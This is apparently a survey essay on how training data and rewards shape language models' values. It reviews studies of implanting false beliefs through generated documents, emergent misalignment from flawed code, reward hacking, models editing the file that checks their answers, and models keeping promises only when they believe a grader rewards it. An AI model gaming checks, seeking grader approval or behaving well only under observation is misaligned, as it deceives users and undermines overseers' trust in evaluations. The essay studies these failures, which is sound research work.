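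The RL in this experiment rewarded the values that the documents taught. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later rewards oppose the values a model was taught. They taught a small model a constitution through documents, example responses and RL, then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules, which it learned to do. The earlier training slowed one kind of misconduct but didn't prevent it, and the model often argued that its rules didn't apply to the case. Some good behaviour survived in situations unlike those where the model had been rewarded for misbehaving.

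Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons for rules helps. One version of their constitution stated the rules without reasons, a second said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from America's interests. Which version was used made little difference to how the models behaved, either before or after the opposing RL.

This result weakens the case that explained values hold up better, and it suggests that adding just any reason to a rule is not enough. But it doesn't refute Kutasov and colleagues. The reason in the third version was odd, since few people think that harming someone is wrong because it damages a country's lead in AI. The experiment also varied the reasons in the constitution, whereas the Claude experiments varied how fully the model reasoned in each response. Finally, it used one small model, with a single run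 of character training per version.

### How deeply a model believes what it reads

Slocum and colleagues tested more systematically whether a lesson is deep. They used the documents described earlier to teach a 70-billion-weight model 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared document training with stating the fact in the model's instructions and with directly editing the parts of the model that store it.

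Document training was the only method that worked well on all three of their measures:

- Generality. When the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, the model relied on the false temperature. The fact also affected its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries, though the questions didn't mention it.
- Robustness. They told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense. Its belief weakened only slightly. It also held out through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. A model that had simply received the fact in its instructions often gave way.
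- Internal representations. A probe is a simple program that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside a model. Ordinary probes mostly classed the new facts as true.

Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A stricter test on a smaller model used probes trained specifically to separate implanted false facts from true ones. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts they identified, because the generated documents may have left traces unrelated to truth.

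Slocum and colleagues point out that their study didn't test values. If values work similarly, text should teach honesty more easily than cruelty, because nearly everything a model has read already treats honesty as good. Researchers could apply the same tests to values. A model that had only learned to praise promise-keeping might fail to consider promises when planning someone's week, or abandon the value after a few clever objections.

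A value could pass all these tests and still not work as a deeply held value should. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents arguing that cheating on programming tests is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in the tests. The model then approved of such cheating when asked directly, in related tasks, when challenged, and when judging its own work. They then rewarded the model for cheating.

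Learning to cheat can make a model behave badly in other ways, but it should have had little effect on the model's other conduct if the model really thought cheating was acceptable. The model that had read the documents behaved worse than one that had learned to cheat without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model that had not read them. Yet misconduct did not spread when the researchers simply told a model, in its instructions during training, that cheating was acceptable.

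A different set of documents, which linked cheating with particular ethical views, worked as intended, and models that read them and then learned to cheat took up those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents are better at creating new associations than at replacing old ones, such as the one between cheating and being bad. Their documents also pushed against common morality, while Claude's constitution mostly agrees with it. The result casts more doubt on the tests of belief than on the constitution, because a model passed the tests and then learned from new experience as if it believed something else.

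### Reading about AI from the start

Claude had already trained on a great deal of text about AI before it saw any documents about its constitution. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such text matters by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens that differed only in the text about AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

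The researchers then described scenarios to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The questions fell into two groups. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about scenarios like those in the first group, but none about scenarios like those in the second.

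| Text about AI during pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios covered by documents | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it rejected that option. A model trained on almost no text about AI would not have had such examples. The improvement on new scenarios suggests that the model had learned more than a list of answers, although a single AI model wrote both groups of questions, drawing on texts about AI safety.

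The advantage survived further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may discourage bad conduct more easily when a model already knows about it. Nora's stories about cheats could similarly help her recognise what to avoid.

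These results come from small models choosing answers to short written questions. The models were too weak to act on their own for long, and their later training included no reinforcement learning. Pretraining on good examples did not protect them from the effects of later training on a narrow set of bad examples.

Researchers disagree about when a model needs to read such text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it in the last tenth of pretraining, or even the last hundredth. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about a constitution had little effect when added late. Models trained on it from the first token ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values and made better choices in moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted. The two studies used different texts and tests, so timing may not be the only reason their results differ.

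#### Descriptions that change conduct

Text can change a model's behavior without giving it examples of that behavior to copy. Hu, Wright and colleagues found this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where they trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. One set of documents described a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. The researchers then gave models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

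In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Haiku, a model from another series, showed a similar pattern. The first set also made Haiku more likely to tailor its political opinions to the user's. The effects were modest and not entirely consistent, since the first set did not increase hacking in one of the other models.

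More realistic training afterwards removed the worst effects, such as the increase in deception, and weakened the rest. Some influence may have remained undetected. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models until they showed very little interest in rewards, then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but the ones that had read about Claude's love of rewards became much more likely to seek rewards. As in Jose and Stastny's experiment, what a model had read influenced what it later learned from rewards, even where its earlier behaviour showed little sign of it.

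Values taught through text do not always last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites work by OpenAI researchers, who found that the effects tended to disappear after models were trained to reason and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests. The lasting effects in the Claude experiments may therefore depend on the later training as well as on the documents.

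### Narrow examples that change a whole character

Example responses can also teach a model more than its trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

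As a control, other copies trained on similarly flawed code, but the requests said it was for a security course. These copies mostly behaved normally elsewhere. The code was nearly the same but the apparent reason for writing it was different, which suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of person who would give such an answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

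*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. A training mixture with 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misconduct, whereas flawed code had to make up 75% of the mixture.

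The researchers then broke the model's internal activity into components and compared them before and after training. One component that became more active usually responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it improved the badly behaved models. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes a character who would likely give such advice more prominent, even in conversations about other subjects.

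If this is right, learning from text is riskier for a language model than for Nora. She can learn how a cheat talks without the risk that reading a few careless answers about car repair will make her one. The same mechanism could also explain why good examples affect more than the behavior they show. Kutasov and colleagues expected that training on some of Claude's traits would bring out the rest of the character described in the documents. Wang and colleagues found that only about 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misconduct that flawed code had caused, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well.

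Nadaf's work supports the idea that the character exists before the bad training. He compared a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity when it read the same words attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked that difference throughout training on bad examples, broad misconduct fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the activity had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so he may have stopped it from learning from the examples at all, rather than from generalising what it learned.

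His results give less support to the finding from the security-course control. Among his own models, the ones trained on flawed code with an educational purpose gave bad answers at least as often as the others, though he did find a small difference between the two groups in the very first step of training. The stated reason may therefore have a much weaker effect in some models than it had in GPT-4o.

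Other explanations are still possible. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises evidence that the training process can more easily find a solution in which the model becomes a broadly bad character than one in which it behaves badly in only one area. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, reporting that a few good examples seemed to cure the misconduct almost immediately, but largely because of differences in response length. When the researchers removed those differences, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

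In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 sets of examples and tested them on eight kinds of misconduct. Models with the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways. For most of the sets, the researchers also trained a copy on the same questions with good answers. Misconduct barely rose in these copies, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers still consider it an open question why narrow lessons spread so widely.

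### Staged tests and borrowed experience

The Claude experiments rely on invented scenarios, so a model might behave well because it recognises a test or because it has learned how good AIs behave in stories. The researchers suspect that the model treats the blackmail scenario as fiction, which makes the second possibility a real concern. They chose models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so the models could not have read about it. The gains on the broader assessment also ease these concerns, but that assessment is artificial too. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

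Claude also wrote much of the text it learned from. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and rewrote the advice it was then trained on, and Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the contributors to the constitution. RLHF had already shaped Claude, so its advice may contain judgement it acquired through feedback. The model could also produce this advice before the extra training when given the constitution, so the training may mainly have made it do so by default.

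The advice experiment therefore can't be used to tell whether a model would learn the same values if neither it nor the writer had ever learned from feedback, though this doesn't show that text is a poor way to teach values. The document experiments remove the learner's share of this problem, because the model that read the documents had only been pretrained, but the writer was still Claude, which had learned from feedback.

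Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a replacement for good RL. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and the later results of Khursheed and colleagues support this view.

#### The missing comparison

To test directly whether text can match consequences, researchers would need two copies of one model. They would train one on text about a value and the other only by rewarding it for acting on that value, then expose both to the same new temptations. The Claude experiments mostly compare one kind of text with another. When they include RL, every version of the model receives it, so the results show that documents add something to RL, but not how far RL could have got without them.

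Anthropic ran a smaller version of its usual alignment training on one model. Misconduct in the honeypots fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. This is a weak test of learning from consequences because the training dated from a period when nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training was conversation, so the model had no chance to take a harmful action and see what happened.

The closest thing to a matched comparison of the two kinds of learning involves bad values. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of flawed code and bad advice. They trained another model, o3-mini, through RL alone, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers on four of the same subjects. o3-mini received only a numerical reward and had no bad answers to copy, yet misconduct spread to other subjects in both models. Under RL, it spread more in a version of o3-mini without safety training, while safety training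 made little difference to GPT-4o. The two models differed in too many other ways for their rates of misconduct to be usefully compared. The grader also only read the advice, so the training did not involve the real consequences of following it.

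## Experiments that teach models values through rewards

Researchers can reward a model for acting on a value without describing the value to it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

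Suppose Nora and Tom have promised to help each other move house. Nora has an easier month if she stays at home on Tom's moving day, whether or not he helps her, and the same is true for Tom. But if both stay at home, both are worse off than if they had kept their promises.

Tennant and colleagues turned three moral outlooks into scoring rules for this game:

- The selfish reward is the number of points the model wins.
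- The duty-based reward is −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for anything else.
- The utilitarian reward is the two players' points added together.

A fourth rule combined the model's own points with the −3 penalty. The table shows the rewards for a single move. The cooperator is a player who cooperated last time and does so again, and the defector is one who defected both times.

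| Model's move | Selfish | Duty-based | Utilitarian | Selfish with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, only the selfish reward favours defecting. Against a defector, the duty-based reward is the same for both moves.

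The learner was Gemma2-2b-it, which has about two billion weights. Its prompt listed the payoffs and the previous round's moves, but labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation. The model was told to choose the move that would win the most points and not to explain itself. The moral rewards therefore trained it to do something other than what it was told, and its answers didn't show whether it understood why.

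In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The model with the selfish reward learned to defect, although this was a poor strategy even for a selfish player. Ten rounds of cooperating with a tit-for-tat player who starts by cooperating earn 30 points, while ten rounds of defecting earn 13. But each reward covered only one move, so it didn't reflect the points the model would lose later by defecting.

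The moral rewards worked as intended. With the duty-based reward, the model almost never defected against cooperators, and with the utilitarian reward, it settled into mutual cooperation. The model with the combined reward defected about half the time but learned not to defect against cooperators. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models gave up only part of their selfish strategy during training, but in later tests they played much like models that had received only moral rewards.

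### Two values with the same reward

Those tests used four other games with different payoffs, new names for the moves and an opponent who played at random. The duty-trained model still almost never defected against a cooperator. It mostly defected against defectors, although during training it had generally come to prefer cooperating. The reward had never favoured either response to a defector.

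The model with the utilitarian reward cooperated in every game, whatever the payoffs. It did badly by the utilitarian standard in one game where players sometimes had to defect to get the highest total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always produces the higher total, so a model that maximises the total and a model that simply cooperates earn the same rewards, and training could not favour the first over the second. Tennant and colleagues suggest this explanation, though they also think the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

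The same could happen to Tom. If his mother praises him whenever his actions leave everyone better off, and keeping his promises always has that result, he may learn either to care about everyone or to keep promises. Which one he had learned would show only when someone held him to a promise to help with a burglary.

Part of what the models learned was a preference for particular action names rather than either value. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the trained models behaved differently. They also tended to pick the familiar action in unrelated prompts that had no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game.

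### From games to other conduct

*Pedagogical Games* examined whether rewards in games can change how a model behaves in unrelated settings. The model was trained only on multiplayer numerical games with no moral language. Afterwards, it took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments.

This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the games were about as complex as the model could handle. In a typical public goods game, four players each have 10 points and can put any number of them into a shared pot, which is then doubled and divided equally. Each point a player puts in leaves her half a point worse off and gives each of the others half a point. Training on games in which two players reciprocate each other's kindness or unkindness did not have the same effect. One possible reason is that cooperation between two players can be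 an exchange of favors, whereas a contribution to a pot also benefits people who put in nothing. The 35% reduction was also the largest, so typical effects were presumably smaller.

Rewards in games can also make a model more selfish elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for winning as many points as possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum between two players. Its answers to a narcissism questionnaire and to a standard measure of how much people care about others' outcomes shifted in the same direction.

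#### The same kind of lesson from worked examples

Models can also learn preferences of this kind without rewards, through supervised fine-tuning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this method on GPT-4o, which originally cooperated too much and paid little attention to incentives. They calculated the best strategies for two imaginary players in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, then trained one copy of the model on each player's reasoning and choices. The first player cares only about its own payoff. The second also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea taken from Kant.

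The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull express the second player's preferences with a number κ between 0 and 1:

value of a move = (1 − κ) × (payoff against what the other player does) + κ × (payoff if both players made this move)

With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 whatever κ is. Defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, which is 4 − 3κ. The player therefore cooperates if κ is more than one third.

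Lu and colleagues then asked both copies about driverless cars that must sacrifice some people to save others. Both said a car should save the larger number. But the self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the Kantian copy was as willing as before. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself.

The copies also differed when they set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt hinted at keeping prices high, all three models charged above the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged almost as much as a monopolist would, and the Kantian copy charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the competitive price and the Kantian copy charged well below it.

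A small set of worked examples was therefore enough to teach preferences that affected decisions about cars and prices. This is evidence against the view that a model has to play these games for points to learn a general preference from them. It doesn't show that examples work better than rewards, because GPT-4o is much more capable than Gemma2-2b-it, the tests were different, and Lu's copies learned from written reasoning, whereas Tennant's models received only a number.

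### Rewarding honesty in conversation

OpenAI researchers have rewarded values in more realistic situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each was designed to test a trait such as honesty, fairness or openness to correction in a situation that made it hard to show. In one kind, a model had to admit that a scientific question was uncertain when it could have overstated the conclusion.

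The researchers mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise ordinary RL run. They compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL computing, but none of the new conversations. The model trained on the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas including deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Rewarding good conduct only in health conversations improved behaviour in other areas too, and training on the new conversations without any about health or science still improved the model's answers about health.

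The improved conduct was also harder to undo. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it, though it followed helpful instructions as readily as before. After later training on bad medical advice, it behaved much less badly on other subjects than a comparison model did. This last result is weaker evidence than the others, because the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL may have provided some of the protection.

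Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using their own conversations. They found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect their conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

The Claude experiments showed what training on documents can add to RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues did no document training beforehand, and their results show that RL can also improve conduct broadly without it. But a reward for honesty in an invented conversation depends on a judgment of what the model wrote, and nobody's health changed as a result of the medical advice.

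### Asking people before or after they find out

A judgment made too early can teach a model to mislead people, as it taught the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving without one is worth 0. The assistant can be honest, in which case she goes home empty-handed, or it can lie and make her 90% sure that one of the televisions has 8K:

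- Immediately after the lie, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. After honest advice, she expects 0. Her rating favours the lie.
- Once she has switched the television on, the lie has earned her −1 and honesty 0. Her rating favours honesty.

Liang and colleagues replace the customer's expectation with an outcome simulated by a second model that doesn't see the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't influence them by what it says, so it gains nothing by trying to mislead. Their mathematical analysis shows that such feedback generally serves customers better.

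Liang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online, who shopped for items with particular requirements. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the item met their needs. The researchers measured utility on the same scale they had used in training.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
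|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those could not tell that one of the assistants was misleading people.

The training also affected how the models behaved outside the shop. Liang and colleagues gave them general tests of whether they make things up. The average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training on ratings that followed an outcome, and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The models trained on hindsight ratings also flattered users slightly less and protected private information better, although none of their training concerned privacy.

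*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also uses training environments with this conflict. In one scenario, a 23-year-old who wants to be a fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The reward depends on how satisfied the user is with the answer, so encouraging the user to smoke can earn a high reward even though smoking will harm them. Safety training before the RL made models less harmful in some environments and more harmful in others.

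Tom's friends can give him either kind of feedback. If he promises to help a friend on Saturday, she thanks him at once. If thanks were all he ever got, he might learn to make promises freely. But she is still his friend on Sunday, when she knows whether he came, and so he learns to keep his promises.

### Cheating and what the instructions call it

Reward hacking on one kind of task can lead a model to behave worse in other ways. In Jose and Stastny's programming experiments, a model's other conduct worsened at about the time it learned to cheat the tests, but did not worsen in this way in runs where it never discovered how to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which rewarded cheating also spread to other kinds of misconduct.

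Jose and Stastny's experiments showed that telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, can largely prevent the cheating from leading to broader misbehavior. The model still cheats and earns its reward as before.

Someone who bluffs at cards learns something similar. If Tom wins a game by lying about his hand, and everyone has agreed that lying is part of the game, his success gives him no reason to lie to his friends. If he tells the same lie and wins the same prize in a game where lying is forbidden, he may conclude that lying is a good way to get what he wants.

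There are at least two explanations for why the wording matters. One, from work on emergent misalignment, is that a model that cheats against its instructions is acting like a dishonest character, which training may make more prominent, whereas a model that cheats with permission can remain obedient. Another, from Højmark and colleagues, is that there is a gap between what developers intend and what they reward. Ordinary reward hacking teaches the model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly, and the new instruction narrows the gap.

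The wording of a training instruction can also determine when a model cheats. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to write programs to solve arithmetic puzzles, but could also alter the file that checked their answers. When the training instruction pointed to this loophole, two models with seven and eight billion weights used it nearly every time. Both almost completely stopped cheating when the researchers removed the instruction for the tests, apparently because they had learned to cheat only when instructed to.

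The method isn't fully reliable. Anthropic's researchers found it hard to predict which wording would work best, and in some of their experiments longer training weakened the effect. Højmark and colleagues mention evidence that the method can still lead a model to generalise in undesirable ways. Timing may matter too, since Jose and Stastny used documents to convey the same message beforehand and this did not stop misconduct from spreading. An instruction is in the model's context when it cheats, but a document it read earlier may not affect how it interprets what it is doing.

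### Behaving well for the grader

A model can also do what its developers want for the wrong reason. During RL, it may start to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that reward-seeking differs from reward hacking.

Reward hacking and reasoning about a grader can occur separately. A program that learned to steer a boat in a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. It was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. Another model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, but write a proper program because it guesses that the grader would catch it cheating. It does what its designers intended only to avoid being caught, like Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change to keep his customers.

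Good behavior in training doesn't distinguish such a model from one that shares its developers' aims, because both give the answer that scores well. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run meant to improve its abilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on generated documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy on documents with those preferences swapped.

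Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader wanted changed how often it kept its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. Even before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. It kept its word 91% of the time, but only when it believed the grader wanted it to, and it often said so in its written reasoning.

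The same trend appeared with preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or developers. RL changed the model's choices comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

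Training a model to hack its rewards had a similar but stronger effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version trained this way.

It isn't clear how common this is. The o3 versions had not received the safety training that a released model would have. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, but the result suggests that RL doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

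If a model does seek reward, more training may not stop it. Punishing it for a lie could teach it that this grader penalises lies, without making it more honest where there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected the test to reward that. Honeypot tests are less informative about such models, which may be behaving well because they suspect that someone is scoring them.

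### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

A trait doesn't have to be the target of a reward to become more common. It only has to occur more often in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Let z be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let r̄ be the average reward. If training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward, then

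change in the share of answers with the trait = Cov(r, z) / r̄

where Cov(r, z) measures how far the reward and the trait go together.

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its answers. Those answers succeed 80% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1:

1. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.
2. The covariance is the average of r × z minus the product of the two averages: 0.08 − 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.027.
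3. The share therefore rises by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%.
4. Each further round multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After ten rounds, the model thinks about the grader in 92% of its answers.

Nobody rewarded the model for thinking about the grader. The arithmetic is more complicated in a real model, because changing one answer also changes others. Still, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes they measured in language models during reinforcement learning.

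Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models. Varied training may be one such pressure. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

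A rough calculation shows how training on varied tasks can favor reward-seeking over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose a strategy's odds are multiplied by 1.6 in every round of training where it is useful, and there are 20 rounds. If all the rounds use the same task, a trick that works only on that task gains as much as reward-seeking does, so whichever was more common at the start remains more common. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each trick is useful in only two rounds, while reward-seeking is useful in all 20. Reward-seeking can then overtake a trick that was initially about 4,700 times as common (1.6¹⁸).

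Real concern for users also does well in many environments, so training in varied environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that could do equally well in training. Two of these motivations earn different rewards only when the grader makes a mistake. If a grader prefers a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", a reward-seeking model scores higher than an honest one, and training favours reward-seeking a little more each time. Better graders reduce this advantage, which is another reason to let raters see outcomes before they judge.

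Redwood Research thinks inoculation prompting may help for the same reason. If the instructions ask for whatever the grader rewards, a well-meaning model will also do it, so it will score no lower than a less well-meaning one. The instructions change which values would lead a model to take the highest-scoring action, without changing the score for any action.

### What the models had already read

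All these language models had been pretrained before they received these rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) measured how much a model's starting point matters by varying how likely it was to produce a target answer before RL began. The target was a particular string of text in one task and the solution to a competition maths problem in another. Whether RL succeeded depended heavily on that initial probability.

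The values a model learns through rewards may depend on its starting point in the same way. Tennant and colleagues kept moral words out of their prompts, but they suggest that common-sense knowledge of the world from pretraining could help a model apply a lesson from one game to another. A model that had never read about cheating would have no dishonest character for reward hacking to bring out, and it would not understand an instruction that made cheating acceptable. A model would also have trouble seeking a grader's approval without some idea of what a grader is.

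Tom's case is similar, since he could hardly have learned from his friend's week of silence without some idea of what a promise was. The experiments with language models show how rewards change a learner that has already read a great deal about right and wrong, but they can't show what the same rewards would have taught a learner that had read nothing.

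## Where ordinary models' values come from and whether they guide action

In the experiments on text and rewards, researchers changed one part of a model's training and measured the effect. An ordinary model goes through every training stage in turn, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about which stage its values come from. They also disagree about where people's values come from.

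### Imitation and the wish for approval

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pretraining and SFT. Developers now also use a large share of their computing for RL with rewards that a program can check, but Byrnes thinks models learn much less from it per unit of computing. A model can learn something from every word in pretraining, while in RL it may write thousands of words and receive a single score. He estimates that if RL used half the computing, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information a model gets from training.

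He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a model with random weights has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of solving a problem, imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

- imitation supplies log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 322 bits;
- RL supplies log₂(0.9 / 0.001), or about 10 bits.

Byrnes still thinks RL matters, since a model that succeeds one time in a thousand is of little use. He thinks a model's character depends on where its abilities come from. Imitation produces behaviour within the human range, which includes some very bad behaviour. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says learned by imitation alone and went wrong in recognisably human ways. RL strengthens whatever raises the score, so he expects a system that gets its abilities mainly from RL to pursue its score ruthlessly. Today's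 models learn from both, and he expects more RL to weaken the decency they learned from text, though he doesn't know how fast.

The obvious objection is that bits measure how much a model learned, not how much that learning matters. The name of a bakery's best-known pastry takes up room in the weights but has no bearing on values, while a change of goal might take up very little. The reward-seeking experiments with o3 support this objection, because a period of RL made the model's promises depend heavily on what it believed its grader wanted, which nobody could have predicted by counting bits.

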